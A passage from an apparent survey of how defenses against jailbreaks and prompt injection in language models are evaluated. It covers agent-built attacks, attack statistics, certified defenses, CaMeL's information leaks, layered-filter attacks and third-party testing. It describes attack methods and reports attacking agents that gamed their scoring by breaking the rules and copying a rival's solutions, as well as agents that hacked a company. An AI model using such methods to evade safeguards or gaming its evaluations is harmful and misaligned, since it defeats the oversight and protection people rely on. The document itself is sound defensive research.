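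A claimed jailbreak must also produce something harmful that the attacker didn't already have. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat a harmful passage, which reveals no real weakness. Early studies often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, and the 2024 StrongREJECT rubric responded to this problem.

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* shows that rechecking an attack's apparent successes can eliminate most of them. A scorer has to guide an attack while it runs, and the simplest way to report results is to publish that scorer's count of successes. When Franco's panel of five judges voted on PAIR's apparent successes against Opus 4.8, it upheld only 15.5%, so the scorer's count was more than six times too high by the panel's standard. The panel upheld 93.8% of TAP's apparent successes against Fable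 5.1, so no single correction factor would fix both counts.

Adding judges helps only if they disagree with the scorer often enough. Franco earlier used a panel of three judges, one of which confirmed 99% to 100% of the cases it judged, so its vote added almost no information. People have checked even the five-judge results only on a small scale.

Attack programs can also learn to exploit the scorer. In the attack on StruQ, the goal was to make the model print a chosen phrase. The attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. This worked because language models in general tend to continue a repetition, so it showed nothing about StruQ itself. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure that none relied on such tricks.

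For any kind of break, someone else can confirm that the defense fails by trying a few of the attack texts on the exact version tested, which leaves only how often the attacks succeed open to dispute.

### AI agents that build the attacks

Until recently, tailoring an attack to a defense took an expert weeks, which is one reason outsiders tested so few defenses. AI agents now do part of this work.

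In an early test, *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 implementations of image-classifier defenses and asked agents to break them without help. The best agent broke 21%. Another agent broke 75% of a set of 24 defenses rewritten as tidy teaching exercises, but only 13% of the real ones, which suggests that messy research code was a large part of the difficulty. The researchers struggled with such code too, and could not get most of the released code they tried to run after a few hours' work. They also caution that success in the benchmark doesn't prove a defense is broken, because some of their versions of the defenses were simplified or badly tuned. The agents they tested are now far behind the best available.

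Turning a published attack into working code has become quick. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model plans the program from the attack's paper, a second writes it, and a third checks it line by line. The system reproduced 30 jailbreaks in an average of 28.2 minutes each, with no engineer involved. The reproductions' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones.

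The individual differences behind that average range from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above, with a typical gap of 5.7 points. The procedure is also biased upward. When a new version fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, the system tried to repair it and kept the repair if the rate improved, but it did not correct versions that came out too strong. This bias is harmless for testing defenses, since a stronger attack is a more demanding test.

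On five attacks, the system's average success rate was 66.5% when the agents had only the paper and 86.3% when they also had the original code. Someone who rebuilds an attack from its description alone may therefore end up with a much weaker one and mistakenly credit the difference to the defense.

When attacks take few resources, it is practical to run dozens of them, which matters because a model can resist most attacks and still fail against a few. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, completely resisted 15 of the 30 jailbreaks. Only five succeeded on at least 20% of the requests, and one of those succeeded on 82%. A researcher who picked three of the 30 at random would have had a 57% chance of missing all five.

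Jailbreak Foundry makes a broad static test easier to run by reproducing known attacks, but it does not adapt them to a defense. Fang and colleagues leave defenses to future work. Two other projects from 2026 let an agent change the attack in response to results. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly edits a program that generates jailbreaks. Each version runs for a fixed time against the target models, three judges score the responses, and the system keeps or undoes the edit depending on the score.

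*Claudini* (2026) applies the same idea to white-box attacks like GCG. The agent started with 33 published methods and their results, and tried to write a better one. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests the agent had not seen, all about weapons of mass destruction, its best method got 80% past the classifier, compared with 47.5% for the best published method.

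The 80% figure is probably somewhat inflated, because it is the best score among about 100 versions tested on those same 40 requests. But a separate measure of how well the attacks worked also improved greatly, so luck can't explain the whole gain. The agent mostly combined parts of existing methods and tuned their settings, and it did much worse in a run that began with GCG alone.

The agent's methods also worked on Meta SecAlign 70B, where they made the model print a chosen word in all 50 test cases. The best published method, after extensive automatic tuning, reached 82%. Nasr and colleagues also broke Meta SecAlign, reaching 96% with an entirely different approach, so it is very unlikely that either break was due to one team's particular setup.

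*Claudini* argues that a credible defense claim should require, at minimum, surviving attacks of this kind. The low cost of these attacks supports the proposal. Each attack on the classifier had a budget of 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take about 12 minutes to perform them, and a little over eight hours for all 40 requests. The agent's fees are extra. By comparison, prize money in the human competition was $500 per challenge, not counting the cost of running it.

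This minimum test, though, can miss weaknesses specific to a defense. The agent developed the methods that broke Meta SecAlign through experiments on unrelated models with random target words, and never studied the defense itself. Those methods are better general-purpose attacks, whereas attackers who knew how MELON and JBShield work found the weaknesses of MELON and of JBShield's two conditions. An agent that reads the defense's paper and code first would be a closer substitute for an expert.

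Agents still need supervision. In one run, an agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the test. It made the attack string longer than the rules allowed, tried one random seed after another, and started each search from the previous best answer. Another agent found that a rival was using the same machines and copied from its solutions, so the researchers stopped it and rewound the run. The first agent's rule-breaking greatly improved its training score but didn't help on requests it had not seen, which is a good reason to keep such requests out of an attacking agent's reach.

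## What a failed attack shows: sample size, budget and proof

One successful attack refutes a claim that a defense stops every attack of a certain kind. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the attacker may have been unlucky, given up too early or used a method that was never going to work. Statistics can limit how much of the failure could be due to luck, and testing at several budgets can help show whether the attacker gave up too early, but neither makes up for a poor method.

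### No successes in *n* attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability is 5%, since a run of *n* failures would be even less likely with a higher *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Unless *n* is small, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The true rate could still be as high as 5.8% after 50 straight failures, and 0.3% after 1,000.

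Small rates matter when attackers can keep trying. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Putting the upper bound into the formula for *K* attempts gives 1 − 0.05^(*K*/*n*):

| Failed attempts in the test, with no successes | Upper bound for one attempt | Upper bound for at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
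| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

A tester needs about 5,840 failures in a row to bring the last column down to 5%. In general, the test must be about 58 times as long as the attack it is meant to rule out.

Test prompts are seldom independent, because benchmark builders often write many of them from one template. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard rough correction, which divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 526 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate nearly doubles. The bound also applies only to the kinds of input in the test. If a model fails on inputs that are common in use but almost absent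 from the test, a test with no failures puts no limit on how often the model will fail in use.

### Uneven requests and attackers who learn

Both formulas assume one fixed *p*, but some requests are much easier to attack than others. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defenses on the same model, with 100 harmful requests and 100 tries at each. The first defense stopped 99.8% of the tries and the second stopped 95.6%. If every request had been equally difficult, the first would have failed at least once on about 18 requests and the second on about 99. Instead, the first defense's 20 or so failures were spread over 12 requests, and the second's roughly 440 were all on the same 10. The first defense is about twenty times better against a single try, but it has no advantage against someone who tries 100 times.

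Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show a similar pattern. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's success rates for adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks: 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

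An attacker can also use each refusal to help choose the next attempt. Later attempts then depend on earlier ones and may be much more likely to succeed, so a tester who sees only first attempts can't calculate how the rest would go.

Jain, Hartmann and Li presented the benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It gave an attacking model up to 15 rounds in each of 21 scenarios and showed it the defending model's earlier responses. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0–1% in the first round and 8.3–19.0% over all 15 rounds. Repetition alone could explain some of this rise, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time. To isolate the effect of learning from the responses, a tester would also need to give 15 attempts to an attacker that ignores them.

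Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Averages also hid individual weaknesses. Attacks succeeded less often overall against Claude Opus 4.6 than against GPT-5.4 (8.3% against 11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

Kaur argues that when an attacker learns from each attempt, the whole campaign counts as one independent trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial. Another trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. By this count, ten failed campaigns give an upper bound of 26% on the chance that the next one succeeds, even if they included thousands of prompts.

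### False alarms accumulate as well

Repeated testing can also make attacks look stronger than they are, which was the concern about the best-of-20 attack on Circuit Breakers. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of *K* harmless responses with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, with 50 tries per request, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would report a successful attack on 39.5% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

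Their experiment with unmodified requests produced both real failures and false alarms. With one response per request, Llama 2 had an ASR of zero under all three of their scoring methods. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% by the keyword check, 80% by the trained classifier and 50% by Qwen3. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put it at about 42%. Repeating the requests did get past the model's refusals, but most of the successes counted by the keyword check were false. Checking such a result takes little work, because a person only has to read flagged responses until they find a harmful one for each request.

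### The evidential ceiling

Kaur asks how much a test result should change a reader's mind. The "evidential ceiling" of a test is the largest factor by which one result could shift the odds between elevated risk and acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget. For evidence of safety from a fixed set of prompts, the best possible result is no harmful responses at all. If the harm rate is *p*₁ when the risk is elevated and *p*₀ when it is acceptable, a clean result changes the odds as follows:

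new odds of elevated risk = old odds × [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]^*n*

AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose none of them gets a harmful response, and a reader initially thought the model's harm rate was equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. The result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by (0.999 / 0.9995)^520, or 0.77, so its probability falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the multiplier is 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7%.

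Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen multiplier τ:

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]

| Harm rate if the risk is elevated (half this if acceptable) | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | Chance that a model with the elevated rate passes all 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 460,514 | 99.5% |

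The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Such suites can provide good evidence about harms that occur about once in a hundred responses, but they are far too small for harms that occur once in a hundred thousand. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for very rare harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

Kaur assumed these harm rates rather than measuring them, and it is hard to tell a rate from half that rate. Many defense claims are easier to test. If a useless defense would let through 61% of attacks and a working one 2%, five failed attempts in a row shift the odds a hundredfold in favor of the working one. Small tests can therefore show that a defense stops the particular attack they use, but not whether it would stop a different one.

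The same formula works for adaptive campaigns if *p*₁ is the chance that the campaign would break a weak defense and *p*₀ the chance that it would break a strong one. If these are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the defense is weak by a factor of nine. If they are 10% and 1%, it cuts the odds by only about a tenth. Kaur therefore asks evaluators to measure *p*₁ by running the same procedure against a system they know is weak, a check that companies rarely report.

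Progent checks each of an agent's tool calls against rules that a language model writes and updates. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on a small agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. A standard prompt injection succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then wrote an adaptive attack that presented the malicious action as routine, to persuade the rule-writing model to allow it, but this succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

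An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They call the result consistent with a strong defense but not proof of one, and they leave stronger, optimized attacks to future work. The defense also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

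### Comparing success rates and reporting budgets

Suppose one defense has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% and another has an ASR of 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two figures to estimate quantities that are worth comparing. A success rate after one try and a success rate after 392 tries fail this condition, however accurately the researchers measured them. The second, measurement validity, requires each figure to accurately estimate what it is supposed to measure.

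Like the judges, the requests used in a test can threaten its validity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some requests in a published set of 160 "harmful" ones asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests in the political category, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A defense that blocks such requests would lower the ASR without preventing harm.

Detecting a difference between two rates takes more data than bounding a single rate. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

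Changing the budget can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on the model Vicuna: DeepInception, which uses fiction, and a method that repeatedly rewords the request. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each. Rewording succeeded on 64%, but it ran five separate searches with up to 25 responses in total. When both methods could use at most five responses, DeepInception reached 66% and rewording 16%. Rewording also had one starting point instead of five in this second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

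Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a curve of success against budget. They also want separate counts of target responses, helper model calls and gradient calculations, as well as the number of searches and the stopping rule. The unmodified requests should get as many tries as the attack, so that readers can see what the attack adds beyond repeating the request.

It must also be clear what is being counted, such as prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful behavior on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The result gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that led to harmful behavior, but no estimate of how often a user would receive a harmful response.

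### Does a higher cost count as robustness?

Researchers disagree about whether a defense is robust if it only makes attacks require more resources. Narisetty and colleagues write that a defense whose chance of failure keeps rising with repeated attempts "reduces incidents; it does not bound them". Zhang and colleagues, who compared the two defenses over 100 tries, similarly write that a defense "has failed as a guarantee" if an attacker gets through on one request in five within 100 tries.

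Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools around fixed rules, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. They do accept that filters and safety training are useful as one layer among several.

Encryption also protects by making attacks require more computation, but every extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. RTV, the proposed replacement for JBShield, made the search about 13 times as long, which is equivalent to adding fewer than four bits to a key, and it still failed on 7% of requests. Computing also gets cheaper, and an attacker who finds a text that works on many requests only has to run the search once and can share the result.

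A higher cost deters casual attackers, so a claim about cost can still be sound if it specifies the attacker, the budget, the cheapest known attack and whether that attack can be reused.

### Claims based on a proof

Unlike failed attacks, a proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. To check a proof, an outsider has to read the theorem, test its assumptions against real attacks, examine the software and work out which harms the theorem leaves out.

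Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit will alter a system's decision. For text, the limit is often a number of edited tokens, as in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026).

*SmoothLLM* (2023) offers a different kind of certificate. The defense makes *N* copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and goes by the majority of the resulting responses. If each altered copy has a probability α of getting a safe response, the defense succeeds with probability

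Σ (from *t* = ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*) C(*N*, *t*) × α^*t* × (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*)

Here C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defense works 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.4, it works only 37% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy would. The result therefore depends heavily on α, which the theorem derives from the assumption that the attack always fails once *k* or more characters of the attack string have changed.

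*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption and found that attack success declines gradually as more characters are changed, instead of dropping to zero. In one of its fitted curves, an attack on Llama 2 still worked about 10% of the time after ten changed characters. The paper proposes a weaker certificate, which assumes only that an attack with enough changed characters fails with probability at least 1 − ε. This is more realistic, but users have to estimate ε from known attacks, so the guarantee depends on the same kind of sampling as an ordinary test. An attacker could also look for strings that survive the changes better.

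Erase-and-Check has a simpler theorem. The defense deletes up to *d* tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If an attacker has added at most *d* tokens after a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request. The defense therefore detects such attacks at least as often as the filter detects plain harmful requests. Someone still has to measure the filter's accuracy, and checking more versions raises the chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake.

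The theorem is correct, but it doesn't apply to a jailbreak written as a story or role-play, because deleting tokens from the end never leaves a plain request. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran 100 publicly available jailbreaks of this kind on six open models. Deleting more tokens made no difference to the attack success rate, and random character changes raised it. The attacks had not been adapted to the defenses, so a careful reader of the assumptions would have predicted much of the failure.

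A proven guarantee can also fail in software even when the theorem's assumptions hold, because proofs usually treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that exploit rounding to break certified guarantees, and proposes a way to calculate limits that remain safe despite rounding.

### Claims based on a system's design

CaMeL, one of the designs that plan an agent's actions before the agent reads untrusted text, splits the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The other model can read untrusted text but can't call tools.

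In CaMeL, hidden instructions can't add a step, but they could still change the data that a step uses, such as the address on an outgoing message. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it, and a policy check uses these records to allow or block each tool call.

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. CaMeL's design supports a claim much better than a low ASR alone, but it is not a proof. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its tracking is sound, and they found two leaks in the implementation.

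One leak involves code that doesn't run. In a simplified example, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. When the balance is high, the variable stays unmarked, and a later step can send an email that reveals it. The other leak comes from a loop, outside the interpreter, that retries blocked plans. Whether CaMeL blocked a plan can reveal one bit of a secret, and further retries can reveal the rest. A fixed set of injections would probably not expose either leak.

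Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. Without attacks, it completed 67% and 71% of the tasks with policy checks off, but only 37.5% with them on. A few injections succeeded with the checks off, but none did in the runs that finished with them on. The test covered only 16 tasks, and Garby and colleagues offer a competing system, so the drop in completed tasks may be smaller elsewhere. Still, anyone quoting CaMeL's security and usefulness together should check that both figures come from the same settings.

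Garby and colleagues' own system has a machine-checked proof that untrusted data can't influence protected actions unless the program explicitly marks that data as trusted. The system resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's plan had marked the file as trusted, so the proof still held. When they removed the agent's power to mark data as trusted, the attack failed, but so did some legitimate tasks. The proof also relies on people labeling data sources correctly and placing checks on every sensitive tool.

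Controls on actions do little to prevent misleading text. A poisoned document can still produce a false summary without triggering any forbidden tool call, and CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent this harm. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports protection of actions and protection of text separately. A small program outside the model decides which actions to allow. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 input configurations and extended the result with a proof that untrusted input can never authorize an action. Protection of the text of the model's answers was only measured, and the system resisted 94% of static injections and 87% of adaptive ones. With 30 adaptive scenarios, the 95% interval for the adaptive rate is 70% to 95%, so the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

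Shkolnikov's adaptive attackers also failed in all 12 attempts to trigger a forbidden action. Those failures alone would leave an upper bound of 22% on the attack success rate. Confidence that untrusted input can't authorize an action therefore depends almost entirely on the proof and on trust in the program that enforces the rule and the people who label the inputs.

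## Checking defenses inside commercial systems

Garby and colleagues found CaMeL's leaks by reading its code. Outsiders can rarely do that with the defenses around ChatGPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights, filters and logs private. The companies do publish figures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

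Published jailbreak figures often don't describe the product people use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that screen conversations in production, so the tests measure only "one layer" of the protection. Someone who attacks ChatGPT faces all the layers. If the attack fails, they can't tell whether the model refused or a classifier stepped in, so the failure is weak evidence about the published figure. A successful attack does count against the model, because the model must have written the harmful answer.

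*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report test results both with and without their safeguards, because either figure alone can hide a gap.

### What each level of access permits

| Access | Re-reading logs | Rerunning the company's test | Building an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Only the outsider's own log of prompts and visible answers | Only if the prompts and judge are public, and only on the full system | Yes, with black-box access, until the company blocks the account |
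| Account exempt from bans | The same | The same, with more attempts | Yes, including long campaigns |
| Model without safeguards | The outsider's own log of undefended answers | Adds the "before" half of the test | Shows whether the attack works when nothing stands in its way |
| Separate guardrail verdicts | The outsider's own log now shows which component refused | Can check the rate reported for each component | Yes, against one component at a time |
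| Internal logs | Yes, the company's own tests | No | No, though the logs may reveal weak points |
| Weights of the model and filters | No | Yes, with the test code and settings | Yes, with white-box access, including harmful fine-tuning |

Companies can grant these kinds of access in any combination. An investigator may receive thousands of pages of internal logs without being able to send the model a single prompt.

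The type of account testers use affects the result. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. A tester who sends hundreds of attacks from one ordinary account may therefore face a stricter model than a newcomer would, while a real attacker can open another account. An account exempt from flagging and bans avoids this problem but leaves the bans untested, and they may be an important part of the defense. Testers should report which kind of account they used.

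"Without safeguards" can also mean two things. The company may switch off the filters but leave the model's own refusals in place, or it may supply a "helpful-only" version, which complies with nearly every request. If testers run the filters on a helpful-only model, almost every block must come from a filter. They can also see whether the model can produce anything dangerous for the filters to block.

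Separate verdicts would answer questions that testers can't settle through the public interface. For example, Fable 5 often returned nothing when Franco attacked it, and a log of empty responses isn't enough to tell whether a filter removed an answer or the model never wrote one.

### Why layers need testing separately and together

Suppose an input filter, a model and an output filter each stop 90% of attacks. If they failed independently, only one attack in a thousand would get through all three. But an attacker who can work on them one at a time needs to solve three fairly easy problems instead of one very hard one.

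Testing only the whole system can make a stack of weak layers look strong, as McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) showed in *STACK*, a study of pipelines built from a model and filters. They searched for text that got past each component in turn, then combined the pieces into one prompt. This attack succeeded far more often than attacks that treated the pipeline as a single block.

Testing only the parts of a system isn't enough either. The whole can be safer than its parts suggest, because text that fools a filter may also confuse the model so badly that its answer is useless. The whole can also be less safe. The law firm Burges Salmon summarizes a 2025 test in which CAISI combined ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with hijacking of the model. The attack worked about half the time and could, under certain conditions, let an attacker control the agent's session remotely and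 impersonate the user. A test of the model's refusals would not have revealed it. OpenAI released fixes within one business day.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate the remaining risk based on how strong individual safeguards are and how well they work together. To make these estimates, they need to know which component blocked each attack. Attackers would also want this information, and McKenzie and colleagues advise companies not to reveal it to ordinary users. A company can reasonably withhold it from the public and still give it to a tester.

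### Tests by government institutes

Government testers have had the deepest access of any outsiders so far. In 2025, UK AISI and CAISI attacked several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around Anthropic's models, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Burges Salmon's summary of the companies' accounts, they got through with prompt injections, ciphers, universal jailbreaks and automated attacks, and Anthropic changed the system's design as a result. UK AISI also tested the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent over several rounds, with helpful-only models and other access that the public doesn't have.

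These are good examples of adaptive testing, since the testers could attack each repaired version again. They are weaker evidence for a defense claim, because the companies described the findings themselves and readers can't tell from the reported fixes how long the next attack would take.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies defines a universal jailbreak as one that supports a harmful project needing many exchanges with the model, rather than a single bad answer. Over six months, the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models, though the testers eventually broke every system. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a 40-fold difference in effort between two models. Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, so the two figures probably come from the same comparison, and the report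 shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

For a system that everyone expects to break eventually, the hours of expert work needed to break it are easier to interpret than an attack success rate (ASR). But these figures go out of date. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and seven hours of a program's time cost much less than seven hours of an expert's. Readers also can't assume that a newer model's greater capability makes it harder to break. Davies reports an R² of 0.097 between capability scores and jailbreak resistance, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

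Access for these tests is voluntary and can change within months. In April, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it published findings six days after the announcement. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, which Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, describes as a first.

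Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official as saying that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration had reversed the request by October 11. Both accounts of the request are based on press reports, and neither company had commented when the articles appeared.

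The institute can still test a model after release, through the public interface if necessary. But a government test of one version does not show whether anyone tested the next one, so a company that cites such a test should name the exact version.

### Bounties and public rankings

A bounty invites strangers to break a defense and pays those who succeed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic ran on an early version of its filters. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions with a single universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded.

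That version also refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a lighter one. In February 2025 it put the new version online for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

These results can't establish that the lighter version was weaker. If both versions were equally hard to break and the 522 participants found one universal jailbreak between them, it would have come from the second, larger group 65% of the time. The results do show why a bounty supports a claim only about the version it tested. Anyone who judged the second system by the first result would have wrongly expected no universal jailbreak.

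Bounties bring in far more people than an audit can, and in the AgentDojo competition the human participants succeeded in every scenario that an automated search also attempted. The main difficulty is knowing how hard people tried. Most participants in an open contest give up early, skilled attackers may find the prize too small, and someone with a working jailbreak may prefer not to submit it. A company should therefore report the hours, the prize and the rules along with the result. It should also report whether it paid for partial breaks, because participants otherwise have little reason to reveal them.

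Outsiders can also test several companies' products without being invited. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ranks models by what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The team tested four models under identical conditions. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

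Stating such a result as a price is useful because it includes the budget. "Held" means only that FAR.AI's own attacks failed. FAR.AI launched the ranking with its own proposed minimum standard for safeguards, so it has an interest in showing that some companies fall short. But the standard includes only defenses that other developers already use, so it is hard to dismiss as impractical.

### When two competitors tested each other

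In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 through the public API. Both companies had first relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models, so the results concern the models' own refusals rather than the finished products.

On jailbreaks, the Claude models did worse overall than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario, though, they did about as well as o3 after OpenAI accounted for its automated judge's mistakes. Rescoring removed an apparent advantage of OpenAI's own model, and OpenAI deserves credit for reporting it.

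Another test checked whether a user could persuade a model to ignore its standing instructions. Human testers had developed the conversations against particular models, and OpenAI replayed the same user messages to the others. Claude did better than o3, which OpenAI says was to be expected because the conversations targeted OpenAI's models. Replayed conversations are static attacks on every model except the one they were written against. If Anthropic's testers had written them against Claude, the order might have been different.

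VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, harder to jailbreak than ordinary chat models such as GPT-4.1. Agreement between two rivals with separate tests is fairly good evidence for a broad pattern like this. The cross tests were less suited to ranking the companies, and OpenAI warned against this because each team knew its own models better.

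A competitor has the skill and motive to find faults in another company's defenses, and it doesn't depend on that company for its next contract. But it may hold back if it expects the other company to retaliate. Readers can't tell from the results whether either incentive affected the testing.

### Who selects the evidence, who pays and who may redact

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the investigation verified no defense claim. But METR is unusually open about the investigation's terms, and they are a good guide to what readers should ask about any inspection of private records.

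OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and assembled the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A search like that misses agents that did something unexpected. After METR pointed out this limitation in a draft, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the agents' main message board. Some of these transcripts overlapped with the first batch.

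METR could then test whether the new set was nearly complete. It drew 100 random messages from a copy of the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It estimated from this sample that the agents in its set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts, many of which had gaps, captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

The same method would work for a defense evaluation. A company's billing or server records list requests independently of its test log, so an outsider could pick requests at random from those records and check whether they appear in the log. But OpenAI supplied both of the records METR used, and METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. Someone hiding an episode could in principle have removed it from both. Signing the log during the run would make that harder.

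The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR added a second round of selection by having OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search them and pick out passages for human review. Some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. METR found no case of the model lying but says it might have missed one. A verifier who uses a company's model to audit that company's logs should at least repeat part of the work with a model from another developer.

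METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A small nonprofit could hardly have analyzed so much material without that access, but it let the company under investigation decide how much analysis was possible. OpenAI at first limited how fast METR could process text, then raised the limit tenfold by the final visit.

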